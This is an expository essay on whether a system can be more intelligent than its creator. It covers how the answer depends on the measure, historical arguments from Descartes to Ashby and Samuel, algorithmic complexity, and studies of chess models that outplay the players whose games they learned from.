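# Comparing the intelligence of a system and its creator: how the answer depends on the measure

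## What does it mean to say that a system is more intelligent than its creator?

Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study whether a system can be more intelligent than its creator. The system is usually a computer program. Its creator may be one designer, a team, the many people whose writing is in its training data, or another system. Ranking the two requires a measure, which is a rule that assigns each a level of intelligence or ability.

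Everyday examples support both the view that creations are lesser than their makers and the view that they can surpass them. The Technium's essay *The Paradox of Up-Creation* notes that most made things lack powers their makers have. Statues do not reproduce, for example, and paintings do not grow. It also cites the calculators that schoolchildren carry, which are thousands of times better at arithmetic than the children will ever be, and chess programs, which must play better than their programmers to beat a world champion. Few people would call a calculator more intelligent than the engineer who designed it, though, because arithmetic is only one of many tasks.

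The claim that a system is more intelligent than its creator is not definitely true or false until the speaker specifies four things: which tasks count and how much, the conditions under which both parties attempt them (time, tools, cost), the rule for combining the results into one ranking, and who the creator is. "Taller" needs far less specification because height is a single dimension. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel call a concept multidimensional when its application depends on how a thing stands in several respects. Their example is "democratic", which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and an independent judiciary. "Intelligent" seems to be a word of this kind, so using "more intelligent" raises the question of how the overall comparison depends on the separate dimensions of intelligence. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional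 Adjectives*, call this the problem of dimensional aggregation.

### Performance, capability and general intelligence

Performance is what a person or system actually achieves on given tasks under given conditions. Capability is what the person or system can do under favourable conditions, and observers have to infer it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a machine-learning system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because a program need not try in the way a person does.

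Performance on a test can understate or overstate capability. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a child may fail a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs simply because the wording confused her. Similarly, a language model that cannot produce an answer in the required format may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A single success is also weak evidence of capability. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) explains that capability is hard to infer because evaluators see only performance on particular tasks, each of which draws on several abilities at once, so they need varied results and a good understanding of how a task's difficulty affects the score. Showing that a designer is more capable than a system therefore takes wider evidence than showing that the designer outscored it.

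General intelligence is ability across a wide range of tasks. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes it as common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many natural and abstract domains. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) sets a higher standard, the full range of human problem solving, but does not require human methods. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence is one quantity that a single number could express.

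### A designer and a system on three tasks

Suppose a designer and the system she built both attempt a board game, a set of programming problems and a list of household errands, each scored from 0 to 100. The scores are invented.

| | Designer | System |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | 40 | 95 |
| Programming | 80 | 70 |
| Household errands | 90 | 20 |
| Average, equal weights | 70 | 61.7 |
| Average, weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 57 | 80 |
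| Lowest score | 40 | 20 |
| Highest score | 90 | 95 |

With equal weights, the designer is ahead, 70 to 61.7. Someone who cares mostly about the board game might give it a weight of 0.6, programming 0.3 and errands 0.1. With the same scores, the designer's total is then 24 + 24 + 9 = 57 and the system's is 57 + 21 + 2 = 80.

The ranking reverses because the system leads by 55 points at the board game but trails by 10 at programming and by 70 at errands. If the weights of these tasks are *a*, *b* and *c*, its overall lead is 55*a* − 10*b* − 70*c*, which can be positive or negative. When programming and errands have equal weights, the system ranks above its creator only if the board game has more than about 42 per cent of the total weight.

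Such a reversal is impossible if one party dominates, meaning that it does at least as well as the other on every task and better on at least one. If the system had scored 95, 85 and 90, it would have led the designer by 55, 5 and 0 points. Any positive weights would then have put it ahead, because none of its leads is negative and at least one is positive. If neither party dominates and their scores are not all tied, each leads on at least one task. Putting enough weight on a task where one party leads then ranks that party first.

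Leaving a task out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Without the errands, the designer averages 60 and the system 82.5. If the errands are kept and the only change is that the examiners mark the board game out of 200, the scores on it become 80 and 190, and the system leads by 93.3 to 83.3 with equal weights. Doubling a scale has the same effect as doubling a weight, so a weight has no meaning apart from the units of the score it multiplies.

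Averaging is only one way of combining results. A buyer who needs a helper with no serious weakness might go by the lowest score, which favours the designer. Someone assembling a team of specialists might go by the highest, which favours the system, 95 to 90. Counting tasks won favours the designer, two to one. In ordinary speech, people seem to use something close to a weighted sum. Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives*, describes a view among linguists that speakers weight the dimensions of an adjective like "intelligent" by importance and add up the results. Two people can therefore agree on every score in the table and still disagree about who is more intelligent.

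One objection to the whole debate is that nobody can say when a machine has passed human intelligence without measuring intelligence quantitatively, which is notoriously hard. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) raised this objection against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that machines would surpass the human level. The objection holds for averages but not in general, because an evaluator can establish dominance by knowing only whether the machine or the human did better on each task, without a common unit or weights.

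Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, however, because each side is better at something. In a remark reproduced on the website organism.earth, the statistician I. J. Good said that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation and people had the advantage in imagination, so neither dominated. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and expect that the abilities of particular systems may stay uneven compared with those of humans. When abilities differ in this way, the ranking depends on how much weight each ability is given.

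*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) averages over all possible problems, following one formal definition of intelligence, and concludes that modern AI was already smarter than any human being, a result it calls somewhat controversial. It argues that one person can learn only a small subset of domains, and that people cannot easily combine their skills in one mind, as an AI could at least in theory. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd for 2020 will probably object to the set of problems, most of which no person has any reason to care about.

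### The conditions and the creator

A score also depends on the conditions of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which human participants receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while the models are given the task without any examples. A gap in the results may then reflect the difference in preparation more than a difference in ability.

Allowing tools makes the comparison harder when one party built the other. Suppose the designer may consult her system during the test without losing time, and knows when to take its advice. She now scores 95 at the board game and keeps her 80 and 90 elsewhere, so she dominates her system. Under these rules, no creator could score lower than her system. It is debatable whether the system's help counts as part of her ability. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the usual view that a calculator spares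 its user the mathematical reasoning without changing the user's mathematical ability. They also note a possible challenge from the extended mind thesis, which holds that tools can form part of a person's mind.

Genewein and colleagues face the same difficulty for the human species as a whole. Better technology and education make people more capable, so "human performance" changes over time. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by fixing the conditions of the comparison. Their artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and must take perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

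Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that would allow the tools, in which a system counts as superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. On the three tasks, adding the designer raises the system's score from 70 to 80 at programming and from 20 to 90 at errands, so she still contributes a great deal. They keep to their first definition, partly because the alternative may be much harder to meet and because it makes it easy for readers to overlook that people would still have to put such a system to useful work.

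The choice of who counts as the creator can decide the comparison by itself. Suppose the designer had a colleague, a strong player who scores 98 at the board game. If the creator is the team, and the team can assign its best member to each task, the creator's scores are 98, 80 and 90. The team then beats the system on all three tasks, and so under any weighting of them, even though the system beat the designer alone by 55 points at the board game.

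### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence

Many claims about machines that surpass their makers use one of two definitions, both of which require much more than being better than the maker at something.

The older definition comes from I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) takes this to mean that the machine's intelligence far surpasses that of every human, which includes its designer, in every intellectual domain. A machine would not meet this definition if even one mathematician could nearly match it in mathematics. Good did not specify how large the margin must be.

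Good did count designing machines as an intellectual activity, and his best-known argument depends on that. Chalmers (2016) restates the argument in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed it, it can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. The first step follows from Good's definition, because designing machines is one of the activities at which the machine is better. It does not follow if the machine is ahead only on a weighted average. In the table, the system scores 80 to its creator's 57 under the second set of weights, but it is still a worse programmer than she is.

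Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Erler and Müller quote from his 2014 book, is looser. It covers any mind, however built, whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all" allows exceptions, which *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates with a hypothetical superintelligence that exceeds a human in all but three of twenty domains. Good's definition would exclude that machine, which would not dominate the human either. The 2021 paper contrasts it with a "savant", a system far above people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator.

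Bostrom's wording also doesn't specify which humans set the standard. Another version, quoted by Wilks (2019), refers to "the best current human minds" and "many very general cognitive domains". Wilks adds that the definition needs the word "many" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. The 2014 definition doesn't depend on how the system works internally or whether it is conscious.

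Good compared his machine with individual people. A machine could outperform the best physicist at physics and the best lawyer at law but still do worse than a large laboratory, so other writers set a higher standard by comparing machines with groups. Genewein and colleagues require a system to outperform large collectives of experts. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as ending in systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole.

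A system is "better than its maker at something" if it outperforms one maker at one task by any margin. The system in the table meets this standard with its score of 95 to 40 at the board game. It fails Good's test on programming alone, whether or not errands count as an intellectual activity, and its lead in one domain out of three falls far short of "virtually all". Even passing these stricter tests would not always show that a system is more intelligent than its creator. Both definitions compare the machine with humans, so a machine could satisfy either one and still be less intelligent than its creator if the creator was a more capable machine.

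Researchers and philosophers have proposed measures of intelligence that differ widely in their tasks, weights and conditions. Some measure the selection or complexity that goes into making a system. One formal theory averages a system's success across environments, giving simpler environments more weight, while an approach based on logic ranks reasoners by what they can know to be true. Psychologists' tests suggest a single composite score for general ability. Evaluators choosing between a person and a machine for actual work also consider speed, cost, reliability and rare failures. In everyday speech, people ask whether the better performer knows more or is more skilled.

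## Does a creator's ability limit what it can create?

In the invented example, the designer scored 40 at the board game and her own system scored 95. According to an old argument, a system could never win such a game through better judgement, because any ability it has must have come from its maker, and nobody can pass on an ability they lack. If that is right, a creator's ability limits the ability of everything it creates.

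René Descartes wrote in his *Meditations* (1641) that a complete cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. He used this principle to argue for the existence of God, and in the *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) he applied the same reasoning to machines. If someone has the idea of a very intricate machine, he argued, the intricacy must have a source. The person may have seen such a machine, studied mechanics closely, or been clever enough to invent it unaided. Ada Lovelace made a narrower claim in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

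Calculators seem to refute the argument, but a defender can reply that the designer of a calculator knows how to do long division and the machine only does it faster. The stronger version of the argument concerns tasks for which nobody has a complete method, such as choosing a move in a chess position too complicated to analyse. According to this version, the machine needs a rule for telling better options from worse ones, and its designer cannot supply a better rule than the best she knows. The machine may then be faster and more accurate than she is, but its judgement cannot be better than hers.

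Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him because he had not worked out in advance what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that anyone who understands a fact immediately understands everything that follows from it. A designer can write a rule for playing a game without knowing how well it will play. But surprise alone does not show that a system is better than its designer, since a faulty program can also be surprising. Turing also proposed building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

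Given enough time, the designer could work through the program by hand and arrive at the same moves. If the program performs 60 million steps per move and she does one step a second without stopping, each move takes her nearly two years. A defender of the ceiling might still argue that she can match the program. The bigger problem with this argument is that anyone who can follow written instructions could do the same, including a child who has never heard of the game. Nobody would say that the child plays as well as the program, because copying out its calculations shows patience rather than skill at the game.

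### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Bibliography* (Asaro, 1999) lists two publications by him on chess machines under 1952: a journal article, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", and one from that March's Macy conference, part of a series on cybernetics.

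At the conference, Ashby set aside machines that win by brute calculation. He proposed that if a mediocre designer can see only three moves ahead, the machine must also see only three moves ahead. Both players then look at the same positions, so the machine can win consistently only by judging them better. The strong version of the ceiling argument is about the same question, whether a machine can have better judgment than its designer.

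Ashby's method was to vary the machine at random and keep the changes that gave better results. Suppose the machine rates a chess position by adding points for pieces and points for freedom of movement, and its designer has only a vague idea of how many points freedom of movement deserves. A random source generates a new value. The machine plays a series of games with each value and keeps the one that wins more. After many rounds, the values may be far better than any she would have chosen. She has to supply the rules of chess, a way of rating positions and the instruction to keep what wins. Any beginner can recognise a win, which is much easier than judging a position in the middle of a game. People who argue for a ceiling overlook this difference when they assume that a designer must supply the machine's judgement ready-made.

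Two engineers at the conference, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information. They were right about the random source, which does not favor good values over bad ones. The information about which values are good comes from the outcomes of the games. A single game that ends in a win or a loss can supply at most one bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. In practice it supplies less, because the better setting sometimes loses, so the machine needs a great many games.

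Bigelow restated the issue as whether the machine or the designer gathers statistics faster. This weakens Ashby's result but does not overturn it. Ashby equalised how far ahead the two players look but not how much experience they have. A designer who played as many games as her machine, and remembered them as accurately, might improve just as much. Whether the machine has outplayed its designer under equal conditions therefore depends on whether "equal" includes practice. If it does, a designer with unlimited time and a perfect memory might still set a limit on the machine's ability, but human designers have neither.

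In the journal article, Ashby asked the broader question of whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Conant's *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981) that reprints the article, links this question to the argument from design, which infers God's existence from the order in nature. Ashby concluded that a machine able to use information from its own experience can eventually show more design than its designer gave it. The complete designer of such a machine is the person together with the environment that informs the machine. Descartes's principle then holds, because the complete cause contains everything in the effect, but the person is only part of that cause.

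### Selection and its amplification

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), Ashby offered a measure of intelligence on which a machine can exceed its designer. He treated solving a problem as selecting an appropriate item from a set of possibilities, such as one move from all the legal moves in a game. His example was a trigonometric identity 13 symbols long. If each symbol could be any of 50, there are 50<sup>13</sup> possible strings, about 2<sup>73</sup>, so picking out the right one takes about 73 bits. Producing possibilities is easy. He calculated that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, would spell out the identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might write it too. But neither the air nor the child is a mathematician, because both produce false equations just as readily.

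Ashby then addressed the critic who holds that a designer's device "can select only what he has made it to select". He compared this critic with a medieval engineer who knew levers and pulleys and concluded that no machine could put out more work than a man put in. A stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running, and energy is still conserved. The burning coal turns the wheels, and its energy can be far greater than the energy the stoker used to lift it into the furnace.

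Selection can also take place in two stages, when someone selects the thing that will do the selecting. A gardener chooses a sieve, which then removes the stones from the soil, and company directors appoint a personnel manager, who then chooses the staff. Ashby measured the effect with an example in which he needs to phone a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a 1-bit selection. It leads to a selection of log<sub>2</sub> 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, when his secretary finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory.

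Given the directory and the two plumbers, the secretary can dial only two numbers, and the employer's single bit determines which. The other 14.6 bits come from the directory, whose compilers knew where Green could be reached. The directory supplies information here as the coal supplied energy in the earlier example. Ashby himself relied on this point, since he held that the degree of a selection depends on the set from which it is made. A person and a machine can select the same object from sets of very different sizes.

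The size of a selection, however, is too generous a measure of intelligence. A sieve that sorts 10,000 lumps into stones and soil makes 10,000 two-way selections, but nobody would call it more intelligent than a gardener. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* defines an intelligence amplifier more strictly, as a system in which one part generates alternatives and another selects among them better than chance, judged by a criterion from outside the system. The designer supplies the criterion and builds the machine, but need not know all the alternatives. Krippendorff accepts that if a programmer explicitly lists all the "good" chess moves, the computer can be no better than the programmer. But it can be better if it computes more alternatives, remembers its successes and failures more accurately, and decides faster and better.

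Ashby had already built a simple machine of this general type, the homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another, and it was designed to keep four needles steady at the centre. When a bystander altered the connections and disturbed the needles, the machine tried new combinations of settings until the needles settled again. Ashby had supplied about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers without working out which would succeed in which circumstances. If only one combination worked, finding it required about 18 bits of selection.

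In general terms, this design couples a solver to the part of the world that contains the problem. The solver is built to come to rest only when a chosen condition holds. The combined system can rest only if each part rests, so it cannot settle in a state where the condition fails. Ashby proved that if the combined system settles at all, it settles in a state that meets the condition. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will settle, or that it will do so within anyone's lifetime.

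Ashby considered slowness the most serious objection to his method and spent most of the rest of the paper on it. If a problem has 1,000 components with 100 possible values each, there are 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations, and no computer could try them all. If the right value of each component can be found independently of the others, 100,000 trials are enough, which at one a second takes a little over a day. Real problems fall between these two cases. The searcher can also work on a model instead of the world, or use past experience to rule out whole groups of combinations. At the optimistic extreme, each test eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, and the time grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities.

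His chess example overstated the difficulty. He imagined ten pieces on each side, each with six squares to move to, and asked how long a machine examining a million possibilities a second would need to search two moves by each player. His answer, nearly a billion billion years, is right only if all ten pieces move every turn. In chess a player moves one piece per turn, so there are about 60 choices each turn and 60<sup>4</sup>, or about 13 million, sequences to search. The machine would finish in 13 seconds. Searching to the end of a game is still infeasible, but looking a few moves ahead is easy, and the first successful game-playing programs combined look-ahead with learning.

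### Samuel's program and his dispute with Wiener

Arthur Samuel, at IBM, wrote a program that played checkers (draughts). In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, in only 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete and partly redundant list of features that were thought to matter. He did not specify how much weight each feature deserved or whether it helped or hurt.

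Samuel tested two ways of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had encountered with its analysis of them. When one of these positions came up again during a search, the stored analysis let the program search further ahead in the same time. After the program had saved 53,000 positions, Samuel rated it a "better-than-average novice". It had improved most in openings and endings, and was poor in the middle of the game, where it could not identify which line led to a win soonest. The other method, generalisation, adjusted the weights on the features while the program played against a stable copy of itself. This is close to what Ashby had proposed, except that the program based its corrections on its own evaluations instead of making them at random.

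The result refutes the claim that a program cannot outplay its programmer. It is weaker evidence about judgement, because Samuel did not impose Ashby's restriction. A computer can search many more positions than a person can, and rote learning made this program's searches deeper. The program's improvement through learned weights is better evidence, because its speed stayed the same and only its judgement changed. Samuel still chose the features, however, and if he had left out an essential one, adjusting the weights could not have supplied it.

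Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, cited these programs to dispute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) reports that the learning programs were clearly better at checkers than their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, roughly twice the time Samuel had reported. They were still clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout. People who had played against them told Wiener that they showed originality, both in tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. At chess, the programs were only fair amateurs, but friends of Wiener's expected a machine to reach master level in 10 to 25 years.

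Wiener argued that a machine can outperform people at tasks without exceeding human intelligence in any way, because it is faster and more precise. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything their machines did, but warned that they might do so only long after the machine had finished, too late to correct it. He also expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level of thought for a long time, though that level would move upwards from tactics to strategy to the considerations behind a choice of strategy. On his view, then, neither machines nor their makers were better on every measure in 1960.

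Samuel disagreed publicly a few months later. In the part of his reply quoted in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He said that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. His view is surprising because his own program played checkers better than he did.

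Whether Samuel's statement is true depends on what "put in" covers. If it covers only what the programmer knew when writing the program, Samuel's own experiments count against it, because he had not known the right weights. If it also covers everything that follows from the instructions and the games played, the statement is true but does not limit how well the program can play. Samuel seems to have meant the broader sense. He was writing about where a machine's aims come from, and a person can give a machine its aims and still lose to it every time they play.

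In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani about another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) treated the question of whether machines have a will separately from the question of what they can do. He still thought Wiener's later fears about automation were excessive, and he agreed with Wiener's earlier view that the danger from machines did not come from an independent will. But he thought Wiener had been too cautious about machines' abilities, because computers were taking over many tasks that people had once considered their own, and the comparison between brain and computer was no longer as one-sided as Wiener had supposed.

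### A measure with a real ceiling: algorithmic complexity

By some measures, a creator's ability does limit what it can produce by computation. The best known of these measures is algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. For a given programming language, the complexity *K*(*x*) of a sequence *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*. A million repetitions of the same letter have low complexity, because a short program prints them all. Most sequences of a million coin flips have complexity close to a million bits, because the shortest way to print them is to write them out in full.

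Suppose a program *p*, running without any input, prints *x*. Here is one way to print *x*. Take the shortest program that prints the text of *p*, and attach a routine that runs whatever text it receives. The routine's length, *c*, is the same for every *p*. The combination prints *x* and is *K*(*p*) + *c* bits long, so the shortest program for *x* cannot be longer:

*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*

A program's output can be more complex than the program by at most a constant. This holds even if the output is another program, so an artificial designer without outside information cannot write a successor much more complex than itself. Descartes's principle is nearly true if "reality" means algorithmic complexity.

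Outside data raise the limit. If *p* also reads data *d*, the routine needs both, and

*K*(*x*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *K*(*d*) + *c*′

where *c*′ is another constant and each program marks its own end, so that the routine can tell the parts apart. A learning program of 10,000 bits that reads game records with a complexity of a million bits could produce a player of up to about 1,010,000 bits. The inequality also covers human creators, provided that a person's thinking is a computation. Let *p* be a complete description of the designer and *d* everything she has ever taken in. Her system can then be no more than a constant more complex than the two together. She personally may understand only a tiny part of either.

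Complexity does not measure skill, though. A billion coin flips are almost certainly more complex than any chess program that fits in a million bits, but they cannot play chess. A short program can play chess perfectly if time and memory are unlimited. It lists every legal continuation to the end of the game and works backwards, choosing at each turn the move with the best guaranteed result. A weak player who knows the rules can write it. A table of the program's moves in every position would be far too large to store anywhere, but by the inequality, the table's complexity exceeds the program's by at most a constant.

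The measure does not account for running time. The perfect player would take too long to be useful within its designer's lifetime, so a practical program has to rely on partial search and learned judgement. When a program improves by playing only against itself, its final state has hardly more complexity than its starting state, apart from any random numbers it used and a few bits to record how long it ran. It can still play much better, because it has computed consequences of the rules that were hard to find. Bigelow and Wiesner's point about randomness also applies here, since the random numbers may add a great deal of complexity but add no skill on their own.

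Data can also contribute skill indirectly, and some models outplay the players whose games they learned from. Measuring intelligence by knowledge gives a different kind of limit, which comes from a theorem about creators who know their creation's code. Complexity limits how much unpredictable detail a creation can contain, but a system can beat its creator at chess without approaching that limit.

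### Von Neumann's threshold

In a 1948 lecture on the theory of automata, John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, noted that machines are normally more complicated than the things they make. A machine tool has to contain, in some form, both the design of its product and the means of making it. If each machine built the next, the machines would therefore become simpler at every step. Living things, however, reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution some of their descendants have become more complicated.

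Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain level of complication can make only simpler automata, while those above it can make others as complicated as themselves or more so. In 1950, Turing similarly compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea put into such a mind sets off few further ideas. He asked whether a machine could be made to go critical, so that one idea would set off many more.

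Von Neumann described a machine made of three parts to show that reproduction without loss is possible. The constructor builds any machine whose description it receives. The copier duplicates the description. The controller has the constructor build the machine and the copier duplicate the description, then attaches the copy to the new machine. Together, these parts form *D*. If *D* receives a description of *D*, it builds another *D* with its own copy of the description. If it receives a description of *D* plus some extra device *F*, it builds *D* plus *F*, again with a copy, so the new machine has a working part that the original lacked.

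Von Neumann had no exact definition of complication, and the algorithmic measure shows why that matters. The parent in the last example carried a description of *F* but did not have *F* as a working part. By this measure, the child is therefore at most a constant more complex than the parent and its description together. The child can do more than the parent because *F* now works, but the plan for *F* still needed a source. In biology, random mutation changes the description and selection by the environment removes most of the bad changes, as in Ashby's method.

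Machines of von Neumann's type do have a threshold for self-reproduction, since a simple stamping press cannot reproduce itself but a sufficiently general constructor can. His argument does not show that machines above the threshold will usually make better ones, because an automaton that copied itself without error could reproduce forever without improving. Nor does it establish where the threshold lies for intelligence.

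### Bringsjord's argument from computability

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, tried to use the theory of computation to show that a machine's ability does limit what it can create. In *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he classed machines by which functions they can compute, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. Some simple devices with a fixed amount of memory cannot, for example, check whether brackets match when the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can. Turing proved that even these machines cannot compute every function. For example, none of them can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If a more intelligent machine must belong to a more powerful class, ordinary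 computers could not produce a machine in a class above their own, and the series of ever more intelligent machines would end there.

The mathematical core of this argument is sound for Turing machines. Suppose that machine *M* prints a program *q* that computes some function. Another Turing machine could run *M* to obtain *q* and then run *q* on any input, so a Turing machine can compute that function too. A computer therefore cannot go beyond the computable functions by writing a new program.

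A lower class of machine can sometimes create a higher one. A device with a small fixed memory can print the complete description of a general-purpose Turing machine, because that description is a finite text that the device's designer can build in. The device could not run what it had printed. The limit on what a creator can create appears at the Turing level because general-purpose machines can run any program another machine writes.

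The more important weakness is the premise that greater intelligence means a more powerful class. Samuel's program played better after it learned, but it remained in the same class. Strictly speaking, every actual computer belongs among the weak devices at the bottom of the order because its memory is finite, yet some play much better chess than others. Chess does not need a higher class, because the game has a finite number of positions and a large enough table could hold the right move for each. Two systems with the same theoretical powers can therefore differ enormously in how well they do every task that anyone sets them.

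Bringsjord has also argued that human minds can do things that no Turing machine can. If he is right, people have an advantage over every ordinary computer on at least some problems, so no such computer could dominate them. Most computer scientists and philosophers of mind do not accept his claim, partly because nobody has shown a person reliably computing an uncomputable function. Even if people could do this, the designer could still lose to her system at the board game, because the system only needs to choose better moves in the time allowed, and every choice it makes could be computable.

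## Who is the creator, and whose ability is the comparison?

Arthur Samuel wrote his checkers program himself, so he was clearly its creator. A large language model, which learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, has several possible creators. They include the researcher who designed its architecture, the company that built it, the people who wrote the text, and humanity as a whole, with its universities, libraries and laboratories. An earlier model may also have written some of its code or training examples.

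These candidates differ greatly in ability. The researcher probably cannot both read Finnish and diagnose a rare disease, but some of the people who wrote the training text can do one or the other. A model that does both moderately well may know more than the researcher but less than those writers know about their own subjects. A team that gives each task to its best member is harder to beat than any one member, as with the designer and her colleague. But a team that cannot tell which member is right may do worse than its best member would alone.

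Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, thought language models were in some ways broader than any individual, in other ways less capable than most people, and less capable than humanity as a whole. He was writing about models that only predicted the next word, so his assessment is out of date for the systems of 2026.

It is not obvious how a model trained only to imitate people could outperform any of them. A perfect imitation of a mediocre chess player would presumably play no better than that player.

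### Chess models and the players they learned from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transcendence* with small language models trained on records of chess games from the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players up to a certain rating, which estimates a player's strength from wins and losses. The models learned to predict the next character of the written record. The researchers never gave them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

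The model whose training data was capped at a rating of 1000 reached about 1450 to 1500, and the model capped at 1300 reached about 1500. A third model, capped at 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues estimated the ratings from 300 games per model against three settings of the chess program Stockfish, which they had calibrated against other programs on Lichess.

The two models that surpassed their players did so only at low values of a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks moves with the probabilities it has learned, so it plays a move 40 per cent of the time if 40 per cent of the players chose it. Lower temperatures favour the more likely moves, and near zero the model almost always plays the most likely one.

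Suppose that in some position each player chooses the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of six bad moves 10 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the model also chooses the best move 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the usual formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the best move's probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73 per cent. Near zero, the model plays the best move every time, although no player in the data was that reliable.

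Zhang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a model imitating players at a temperature of 1 cannot outperform the best of them. If *k* players contribute equally and face the same positions, a perfect imitator's average result is the average of theirs, (*R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R*<sub>*k*</sub>) / *k*, which cannot be higher than the best player's. Low temperature changes this because it works like a majority vote. When players make different errors, the votes against the best move are split, so that move can still get the most votes.

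The players need not be equally good in every position. Suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions and elsewhere choose at random among 20 legal moves. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other nine each find it by luck a twentieth of the time. Averaged over the ten players, the best move therefore has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5 per cent, against 4.5 per cent for each wrong move. A system that always plays the most common move would always be right, although each player alone is right only 14.5 per cent of the time.

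Voting makes play worse when most players share the same error. If 60 per cent of them fall into a trap and 40 per cent avoid it, the model at a low temperature falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model did not improve because the errors were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who also blunders at random, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000.

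They found some support for this in the data, since players' moves varied less in the sets with higher caps. However, their measure covers only positions that many games share, which leaves out most of the middle game. Another possible explanation is that small models playing without being shown the board were close to their limit, since the other two models also stopped at about 1500.

The model capped at 1000 surpassed only some of the candidates for its creator:

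| Possible creator | Did the model play better? |
|---|---|
| Any one player in the training data | Yes, by about 450 points or more |
| The same players, voting on every move | Not tested |
| The research team | Not reported |
| Humanity, including its best players | No |

If the voting explanation is right, the players might have done about as well as the model by voting among themselves. The model would then have surpassed every individual without surpassing the group. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

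In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied majority voting and two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They used facts about fictional people and places so that a model could not already know the answers. They first repeated the voting result. Each of 100 simulated writers knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. After further training on the writers' text, the older language model GPT-2 answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

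Real people often share misconceptions, so a vote may favour the wrong answer. A model can still learn the right one if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues give this condition for the model to surpass both:

E[(*r*<sub>*a*</sub> − *r*<sub>*b*</sub>)(*g*<sub>*a*</sub> − *g*<sub>*b*</sub>)] > 0

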